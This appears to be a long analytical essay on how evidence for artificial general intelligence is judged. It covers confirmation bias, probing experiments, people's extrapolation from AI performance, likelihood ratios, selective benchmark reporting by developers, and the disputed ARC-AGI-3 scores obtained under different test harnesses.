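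They also report that models' scores on ARC-AGI don't closely match their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This mismatch is a good reason not to treat one puzzle test as a measure of general usefulness, but it is weaker evidence against a general ability, because scores on most other benchmarks agree well.

A realist can reply that a general ability is useful because it predicts performance on untested tasks. Dhar and colleagues answer that overlapping demands and shared training could explain the correlations between test scores just as well, so intelligence adds nothing to the measurement. They are right that prediction needs only the correlations, but how far the correlations extend to untested tasks depends on their cause, as in the deep and contingent worlds.

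The breadth view therefore requires more testing, because a tester who can't rely on a common ability has to sample the whole range of tasks the claim covers.

Dhar and colleagues recognize that systems with the same average score can differ in important ways, since one may fail only the hardest tasks while another fails easy ones. They propose plotting success against difficulty and treating a smaller spread of successes along the difficulty scale as greater generality. By their formula, though, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder gets a generality of 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets only 0.11. The formula measures how concentrated a system's successes are, so a second number is needed to measure how far up the difficulty scale they extend. Both numbers require testers to place tasks from different fields on one scale of difficulty,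 which is the same problem as deciding whether points on different tests are comparable.

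## Confirmation bias in reading results, for and against AGI

High scores across many benchmarks could come from one general ability or from many skills trained together. People often interpret such ambiguous evidence in line with what they already believe. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes this tendency as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. It can lead someone who expects AGI to read too much into a success, and someone who doubts AGI to read too much into a failure.

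### How people test their own ideas

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. The psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

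The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 students got it right the first time they announced a rule. Most of the others had a narrower rule in mind, such as numbers that go up by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which always fitted the real rule as well. On average, the 22 students who announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four sets, while the six who were right had tried eight. Slightly more than half the time, students who had learned that their rule was wrong still chose a next set that fitted it.

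Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this behavior is often sensible. They call it a positive test strategy, meaning that people test cases in which they expect to find the property they are looking for. Whether it misleads them depends on how their guess relates to the truth. Suppose a student guesses that the numbers go up by two:

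| True rule | Compared with the guess | A set that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Broader | 2, 4, 7, which breaks the guessed rule but fits the true one |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1, 3, 5 or 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1, 3, 5, which fits the guessed rule but breaks the true one |

Positive tests, which try cases that fit the hypothesis, can never show that it is wrong when the true rule is broader than the hypothesis, as Wason designed it to be in his puzzle. They are the only tests that can show the error when the true rule is narrower.

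The table also applies to beliefs about AI. Someone who believes that a system is general expects it to succeed at a very wide range of tasks. If the system is really narrower, the right way to find out is to try tasks that a general system should pass, as long as they come from the whole range. Someone who believes that a system succeeds only at tasks like those in its training data is in the same position as Wason's students. If the system is really more general, more successes at familiar tasks will never reveal it, so the skeptic has to try unfamiliar ones.

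Klayman and Ha also describe experiments in which students did much better when other experimenters labeled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of telling them whether it fit the rule. The students then treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and tested examples of both. A similar change could help people reading AI results, since "this system has several narrow skills" is easier to test when stated as its own hypothesis.

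### Other errors that lead to the same conclusion

Suppose a model passes a law exam, and four people say it can reason as well as a lawyer. A researcher who predicted this years ago shows confirmation bias by citing the pass and ignoring three legal tests the model failed. A user who chats with the model every day pictures a person behind its answers and assumes it has everything else a law graduate has. This is anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to things that aren't human. An investor repeats the claim because it raises the value of her shares, whether or not she believes it. A newcomer with no opinion about AI over-generalizes from one exam.

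These errors need different remedies. The newcomer needs more results, but more results may not help the researcher, who will pick out the favorable ones. The investor may understand the evidence well, so other people need an independent check on what she tells them.

The errors also reinforce each other. In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that AI research combines large financial incentives with an opaque technology that is meant to resemble people. They cite a theory that people faced with such a technology use their own experience as a template, partly because they want to predict what it will do. But they note that confirmation bias doesn't require a personal interest, since people can favor a hypothesis simply because they happen to be thinking about it.

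### A map of the world from an untrained network

Altmeyer and colleagues ran several experiments to show how easily people could mistake an ordinary result for a sign of general intelligence. They were responding to a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that claimed language models had learned literal maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark gave place names to models including Llama-2 and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They then fitted a linear probe, which uses weighted sums of the activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The claim went viral, and people took it as evidence that language models do more than imitate patterns in text. Gurnee and Tegmark later published a more cautious version.

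Altmeyer and colleagues tried the same method on a network that nobody could credit with understanding anything:

1. They took 4,217 places from the same dataset, all in countries that ranked in the top ten at men's soccer.
2. They described each place with ten features, including noisy versions of its latitude and longitude, and added 490 columns of random numbers.
3. They passed these through a small network with 400 artificial neurons and random connections, and never trained it.
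4. They fitted a probe to the activations for 3,374 of the places and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 843.

The predictions were imperfect, but the activations contained usable information about location, so a probe can recover coordinates from a network that has learned nothing.

However, the untrained network had a much easier task than Llama-2. Each noisy coordinate was half the true value plus half of a random number, typically no larger than about 5 degrees, so doubling the input gave the rough location of the place. Llama-2 received only names, so it must have learned the locations during training. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that its training data very likely contained coordinates or text closely related to them. This explains where the information came from, but a student who learns geography from an atlas also gets the information from a source. An untrained copy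 of Llama-2 that received only place names would have been a fairer comparison.

The experiment shows that a successful probe is weak evidence of understanding, because it detects only that information is present. Altmeyer and colleagues made the same point with principal component analysis, the method researchers use to find a general factor in benchmark scores. When they applied it to interest rates on US government bonds, the first component followed the average level of the rates and the second followed the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists routinely use this method and don't treat such results as evidence that it understands bonds.

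### An inflation probe that responds to birds

In another experiment, Altmeyer and colleagues used a real language model, FOMC-RoBERTa. Other researchers had trained this small model to sort sentences from the US Federal Reserve by whether they favor higher interest rates, lower ones or neither. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes that predicted inflation from the model's activations. The probes did about as well as simple forecasts based on past inflation, and probes on later layers usually did better than probes on earlier ones. A researcher who wanted to believe that the model understood the economy could have accepted these results as evidence and done no further tests.

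Altmeyer and colleagues tested the probe on made-up sentences, ten each about rising prices, falling prices, rising bird numbers and falling bird numbers. A typical price sentence warned of a drift into deflation, and its counterpart warned that a shortage of doves would lead to "dovelation". They wrote half of the sentences and had ChatGPT generate the rest. They compared the probe's prediction for each sentence with its average prediction for random noise.

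The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices and lower inflation for those about falling prices, as it should have if it reflected an understanding of prices. Sentences about birds should then have made no difference, but its predictions also rose when the number of birds increased and fell when it decreased, although by less than for prices.

The smaller response to birds means that the activations distinguished the two subjects to some extent. The bird sentences also copied the wording of the price sentences, and the probe was trained only on Federal Reserve sentences, so it could not have learned that some sentences are irrelevant to inflation. The error may therefore lie in the probe rather than the model. Altmeyer and colleagues have good evidence that the probe's success did not demonstrate understanding, but the bird result does not show that the model lacked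 it.

They attribute such mistakes to weak null hypotheses. A null hypothesis is the claim that nothing special is going on, which researchers try to reject. If the null hypothesis is that a model contains no information about geography, almost any model trained on the internet will refute it. Showing understanding requires rejecting a stronger null hypothesis, such as that the model has only combined patterns from its training data. Only a result that combining those patterns would be unlikely to produce is evidence against it.

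Altmeyer and colleagues think AI researchers often skip this step because much of their work is engineering. A team that builds a faster or more accurate system can show that it beats the previous one without explaining why. A claim about AGI needs an explanation, and they place the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. For example, Google DeepMind described AlphaGeometry, a program that solves difficult geometry problems, as a milestone on the way to AGI. They object that logic programs without a language model began proving geometry theorems in the 1950s, so a narrow system could plausibly solve these problems too.

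Their experiments tested interpretations of a model's internals, not of its benchmark scores. The reasoning about null hypotheses applies to both, but the experiments cannot show how often a narrow system would pass a given benchmark.

### How people extrapolate from what they see a model do

Most people form their opinion of AI from a few successes and failures. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this process using 18,972 examples of people's predictions. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

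For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. BERT, a small language model, could partly predict the changes they did make. According to its predictions, participants were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). They therefore didn't treat every success as a sign of general ability.

But they did expect related abilities to go together, and models often violated this expectation. In one soccer puzzle, a version of Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a player held after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a similar puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed.

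Vafa and colleagues show how a better model can therefore produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a user correctly works this out and asks it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user assumes it can do all three and gives it equal numbers of questions on each. The second model can do more than the first, but it gets only 67% of its questions right, compared with 100% for the first.

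Vafa and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in eight real models. When they weighted right and wrong answers equally, people's expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When they simulated a very cautious user, who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure that it will be right, GPT-4 had the lowest score of the eight, 0.379. The gap was small, since the highest score, from a much weaker model, was 0.392. They also used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs for this comparison, because no one had made these decisions about the actual models.

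Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, identified one reason for such errors. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest. Participants in another experiment expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found hard. As problems got harder for people, participants' predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their predictions for a person. Participants also raised their opinion of ChatGPT most after it solved a hard problem, and lowered it most after it failed an easy one.

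Judging wider ability from one task makes sense for people, since someone who can't add is unlikely to know calculus. For AI it can mislead in both directions. ChatGPT has passed a business school exam, which may make it look like an expert in everything easier, but it has also miscounted the letters in "strawberry", which may make it look useless.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether practice corrects the error. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would solve 72% of an equal mix, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot,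 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% chose the best plan. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box" without human features, 15% used it for everything and 73% chose the best plan.

They also ran a field experiment with parents and expectant parents, using an AI chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. All participants saw conversations with equally useless answers, but some saw more understandable mistakes than others. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat or, less understandably, advice on baby food. Among people who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Only 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes did so, although the chatbot answered most questions well.

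Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, came closest to measuring a belief in general intelligence. They asked 203 online workers to answer trivia questions about art, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how well another person or an AI system had done. The people and AI systems being judged had similar scores on each subject. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right out of 12 than they did themselves, but another person to get only 0.8 more.

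Other participants learned the true scores after each of 16 rounds. They gradually adjusted their estimates, but still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people. They also expected an AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely related than a person's, although the real patterns were nearly the same. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. The initial expectation had some basis, since AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but people changed it too little after seeing evidence about the specific system they were judging.

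These studies mainly measure over-generalization and the use of human standards. Participants had no theory about AGI to defend, although the slow adjustment Kelly and colleagues found resembles confirmation bias.

None of the studies measured the bias in AI researchers. Kelly and colleagues note that their workers didn't necessarily know much about AI. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that experts are vulnerable too, because their careers depend on publications and citations, but they infer this from general research in psychology. Experts' knowledge of how models fail could protect them, but they have often taken a public position, which could make them more biased. A study could test this by showing two groups of AI researchers the same paper with opposite results and checking whether those who liked the result rated the methods more favorably.

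### How much a pass should change someone's mind

Altmeyer and colleagues describe one form of the bias very precisely. People ask how well a result fits their own hypothesis, but not how likely the same result would be if the hypothesis were false. Probability theory combines both in the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over its rival:

likelihood ratio = P(pass if general) / P(pass if narrow)

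new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general capability and an 80% chance that it has only a collection of narrow skills. The odds of general capability are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The system then passes test A, whose tasks resemble common training data. A general system would pass it 95% of the time and a narrow one 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. The pass raises the odds to about 0.30, or a probability of about 23%.

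Test B uses tasks of an unfamiliar kind. A general system would still pass 95% of the time, but a narrow one only 10%. The likelihood ratio is now 9.5, so a pass raises the odds that the system is general to about 2.4, or a probability of 70%.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is general |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | 0.20 |
| Passes A | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Passes B | 9.5 | 0.70 |
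| Passes ten near-copies of A, wrongly counted as independent | 5.6 | 0.58 |
| Passes the same ten, counted as one test | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Fails A | 0.25 | 0.06 |

A general system would pass 95% of the time in both cases, so a person who considers only that will find the two passes equally impressive. They differ only in how often a narrow system would pass.

The row with ten near-copies shows how a long list of successes can mislead. If the tests were independent, the ratio would be 1.19 to the tenth power, or about 5.6. But if they are so similar that any system passes all of them or none, nine of the ten add nothing and the ratio stays at 1.19. Real benchmarks usually fall in between. For example, nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, so success on all 12 is much weaker evidence than success on 12 unrelated tests.

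Failing test A would be stronger evidence than passing it. A general system would fail 5% of the time and a narrow one 20% of the time, so a failure would lower the probability that the system is general from 20% to about 6%. Failing an easy test can therefore be useful evidence against general capability, even though passing it is almost no evidence for it.

People can also disagree about a result without any bias. If an optimist starts at 60% and a skeptic at 5%, a pass on test B should move them to about 93% and 33%. Both have then updated correctly. Bias enters when someone's prior belief affects the likelihood ratio they assign. An optimist may assume without checking that a narrow system would almost never pass test A, and a skeptic may assume that it would usually pass test B.

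The figures in this example are invented, and in practice the chance that a narrow system would pass is hard to estimate. Contamination raises that chance, and a developer who reports only the best results makes a narrow system look more successful than it is. Researchers can get a rough estimate by giving the test to systems that everyone agrees are narrow, much as Altmeyer and colleagues used an untrained network. Such checks help make a test severe, meaning that a false claim would probably fail it.

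### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The likelihood ratio also applies to failures, which count against general capability only if a general system would have been less likely to fail than a narrow one. Skeptics who overlook this make the same mistake as enthusiasts who don't ask whether a narrow system would have passed.

This point was central to a dispute over an Apple study in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly, pairing DeepSeek's R1 with V3, for example. The models attempted four kinds of puzzle that the researchers could make harder by adding pieces. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

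On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that extra reasoning delays this collapse but does not overcome the models' fundamental limits.

Alex Lawsen replied with *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that the tests treated an inability to write out a very long answer as an inability to reason. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, 15 disks would require more than 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could produce in one answer, so even a model that knew the method perfectly would score zero.

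Small error rates also matter more in long answers. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It would complete the 127 moves for seven disks in about 28% of attempts, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks in only about 0.003%. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though its ability to choose the next move had not changed. Lawsen suggests letting models present solutions in other ways, which would separate whether a model understands a method from whether it can carry it out. For instance, a model could write a short program that lists the moves.

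His other main objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all cross if the boat holds only three people. If the researchers mark every model wrong on an impossible puzzle, a general system and a narrow one are both certain to fail, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result provides no evidence about which kind of system was tested.

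Output limits and impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures. A reasoning model from the Claude family solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Lawsen argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, and he has a point, because each move in the tower follows from a simple rule while the river crossing requires a search through possibilities. But searching is part of reasoning, so the failure still counts against the models tested.

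The study therefore gives good evidence that those models had trouble with certain short puzzles, but much weaker evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. A skeptic who cited only the collapse to zero relied on the least informative part of the results, while an enthusiast who dismissed the whole study because some puzzles were impossible ignored the good evidence from the short ones.

### Human-centered standards and failed forecasts

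The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people can judge AI unfairly by taking humans as the standard. One version of the error they describe is to overlook an obstacle that prevents a model from showing an ability it has, such as the output limit in the tower puzzle. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem just because people solve it differently. Vannacci's argument from text prediction comes close to this second error.

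Their charge doesn't excuse every failure. How a system solves a problem is relevant if its method works on familiar cases but fails on others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that models give confident ratings of news sources on thin evidence. This is more than a complaint that the models are unlike people, because a model that doesn't detect weak evidence will make mistakes that matter to its users.

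Skeptics have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI scores on competition mathematics problems. At the time, the best system scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best system scored about 50%.

A forecaster who keeps making errors in the same direction, and explains each one away instead of adjusting the next forecast, shows signs of confirmation bias. One bad forecast is not evidence of bias, because anyone can be surprised. Optimists have been wrong as well. Turing's fifty-year forecast turned out to be too short, and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

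### When changing a test is justified

People who defend AI often complain that skeptics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The complaint is sometimes fair, but a success can also show that the test was bad.

In 1979, for example, Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do nothing but play chess. The sensible conclusion was that chess is a poor test of general intelligence.

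Suppose a skeptic says before a test that a narrow system has a 10% chance of passing. With the earlier figures, a pass should then raise the probability that the system is general from 20% to 70%. If the skeptic decides after the pass that a narrow system had an 80% chance, the probability rises only to 23%. People were justified in making this kind of revision after Deep Blue won at chess, because they could see that it was narrow without relying on the chess result. Without such independent evidence, the skeptic is just refusing to accept the result.

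Three things help to distinguish a justified revision from an evasion. Someone should be able to show that the test is faulty without appealing to who passed it. The objection should also apply to results the critic likes, so a skeptic who rejects high scores on a faulty test can't keep citing low scores on it. And the critic should say what result would now count as success.

| Change | Reason for it | Assessment |
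|---|---|---|
| OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified | Engineers found faulty tasks, and models had seen the solutions | Justified: the faults are documented and distort scores in both directions |
| Epoch AI corrects FrontierMath | Many problems contained errors | Justified: the corrections mostly raised scores |
| ARC Prize replaces ARC-AGI with harder versions | People still found the new tasks easy and AI did not | Consistent with Chollet's criterion, but no single version can settle the matter |
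| Vannacci asks for behavior beyond what a model's mechanism can explain | The mechanism is enough to explain the behavior | An evasion in effect: no machine could ever meet the standard |

ARC-AGI is the most difficult case. By Chollet's criterion, AGI has not arrived while people can still create tests that are easy for people but hard for AI, so making a new test after each success follows from his rule. A critic can fairly object that this could go on for a very long time, with each new test covering a smaller weakness. It then matters whether the remaining weaknesses are important, such as an inability to learn from experience, or trivial.

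Supporters of AGI claims can also move a threshold by lowering it, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of doing this. Chen and colleagues reject a stricter standard because hardly any people would meet it, a reason that doesn't depend on any model's results. But they published their standard in 2026, after models had won the olympiad medals it mentions, and the comment alone doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same standard before knowing that the models would meet it.

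## How the choice of results and test conditions shapes a claim

Setting a standard after seeing the results can inflate a claim. Whoever announces a result can also inflate it by choosing which tasks to show, which runs to count and which software to put around the model. These choices can mislead a reader who has no confirmation bias, even when every statement is true.

The problem is older than language models. In the 1960s, several American laboratories were teaching computers to read handwriting, and each tested its methods on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers collected characters from 50 people and tried a rival method on them. Its inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, but it got only 19.6% on the Bell Labs characters.

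### "Sparks of AGI"

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on an early version of GPT-4. They wrote that the model could reasonably count as an early but incomplete AGI.

In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 researchers, which describes a general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. An AGI would have these abilities at or above the human level. The 1994 definition has no tests or threshold, so Bubeck and colleagues had to decide what counted as evidence of each ability. They acknowledged that GPT-4 fell short on two of them, because it planned poorly and could not update itself from experience.

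Most of the evidence in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" came from demonstrations the researchers devised themselves. They asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, to draw a unicorn in a language for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They had good reason to prefer strange requests, because they did not know what was in the training data and had to assume that the model had seen every existing benchmark.

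A demonstration shows that a model can do something, but not how often it does it. Suppose researchers try 50 unusual requests and print the ten best answers. A model that succeeds 90% of the time gives them about 45 successes to choose from, and one that succeeds 30% of the time gives them about 15, so the printed examples could look equally good for both models.

Bubeck and colleagues also reported failures. GPT-4 correctly solved only 58% of short arithmetic problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. The researchers warned that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

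Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly, because Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had early access to the model, and OpenAI trained it further before releasing it to the public. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that nobody could test the claim without access to the model and its training data. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the *New York Times* that big companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations. The claim could still be true, but readers had to rely on the judgment of people whose employer had a stake in the answer.

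### Which benchmarks developers mention

Someone chooses which benchmarks to include in a table of scores, even though the table looks less selective than a set of demonstrations. When Google launched its Gemini models in 2023, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result so far on 30, according to Orr and Kang.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in the announcement of a single model. The most popular, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. A reader who sees a high score therefore often can't look up a rival's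 score on the same test.

Developers also disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that mentioned it presented it as one. Others put it under "Reasoning", and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had also written or co-written 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models.

Low overlap doesn't prove that developers hide bad results. The sample includes models that produce images, sound and video, which need different tests from a chatbot. Baack and colleagues also left out the technical documents that accompany many models, and they could not see which results developers had omitted, so they could not measure selective reporting.

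Baack and colleagues read the papers that introduced five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one of these tests appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. Two of them, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, were designed to track progress toward the "Expert" level of the AGI scale by Morris and colleagues. That scale has no list of tasks, so a good score on college-level questions can't show that a model has reached the "Expert" level.

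GPQA Diamond was designed to provide hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI when they can't easily check its answers, and 90% of its questions are about chemistry or physics. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes its benchmark as the final academic one of its kind, but adds that a high score alone would not suggest AGI. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the mentions in the sample came after that review.

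Baack and colleagues argue that the aim of measuring progress toward AGI has partly replaced the question of what these tests measure. They base this explanation on five papers, which is a small sample, and don't extend it to the whole category. There is more direct evidence that developers keep citing a test after critics find serious faults in it.

### How the best of many results overstates a lead

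Selecting results can create an apparent lead even when every test is fair. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. Random error will still make one of them look better on each benchmark. If the error in each measured lead has a standard deviation of 2 points, about two-thirds of the leads will fall between −2 and +2, and their average will be close to zero.

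Now suppose the developer announces only the best result. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, any single lead has a 96.6% chance of staying below 3.65 points. For the best one to stay below that figure, all 20 must do so:

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50

The best result's lead therefore exceeds 3.65 points half the time and averages about 3.7 points. This average grows as the developer tries more benchmarks.

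| Benchmarks tried | Average best lead between two equal models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Announcing several results helps only a little, because the best five of the 20 would still show an average lead of 2.4 points. The usual checks for chance also fail. Two equal models would produce a lead of at least 3.3 points only 5% of the time on one benchmark chosen in advance, but 64% of the time on at least one of 20 benchmarks. If the developer ran the winning benchmark again with fresh errors, the lead would average zero.

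The same thing can happen when a developer runs one benchmark under several settings and reports the highest score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, says its scores are the maximum at any "effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Choosing the maximum may add a point or two, but it can't explain the result that attracted the most attention. On ARC-AGI-3, the page reported 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

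### What ARC-AGI-3 asks and how it scores

The ARC Prize Foundation makes ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games without instructions, and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so knowing a lot of facts shouldn't help.

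ARC Prize published 25 games and keeps two private sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and one for its own competition. *Schema* (2026), which presents another system for playing the games, notes that neither private set is open to general academic use, so its experiments used the public games. Independent researchers therefore can't simply repeat the official tests on Astra.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI later used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

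The score rewards economy as well as success:

level score = (h / a)²

- h is the number of actions in the human baseline for that level.
- a is the number of actions the system took.

ARC Prize sets h to roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline describes a typical successful player. If h is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25% on the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but no more than 100% on a game.

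Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that completes all five but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. A score of 62.7% therefore reflects both the levels completed and the actions used, not the share of games solved. It could come from a system that finishes everything with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matches the baseline on the levels it completes but fails some of the later ones.

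When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. It traced the two models' failures to their reasoning. For instance, they sometimes beat a level without learning how the game worked.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize at first excluded special harnesses from its official results after seeing how much they could help. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such software mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote it.

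In July, OpenAI offered another explanation for the low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol then rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while writing only a sixth as much text. Some of the failures that ARC Prize had traced to GPT-5.5's reasoning may therefore have come from the test software.

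When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games with two setups, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
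|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 points |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000, than the run that scored 62.7%, which cost about $26,000. The 99.9% score is the best of several adapter runs, but the others were so close that choosing it added only about one point.

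The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. A model in that setting should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from keeping a better record of the game.

ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. But R&D World notes that these counts come from the adapter run at maximum effort and cover only the levels Astra completed. They don't describe the run that scored 62.7%.

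### Which score is fairer

The case for the higher figure is strong. The people who set the human baseline remembered their earlier moves and why they had made them. Nobody would accept a baseline from players who forgot everything between moves except what they had written down. OpenAI also trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a test that removes it measures a setup few customers use.

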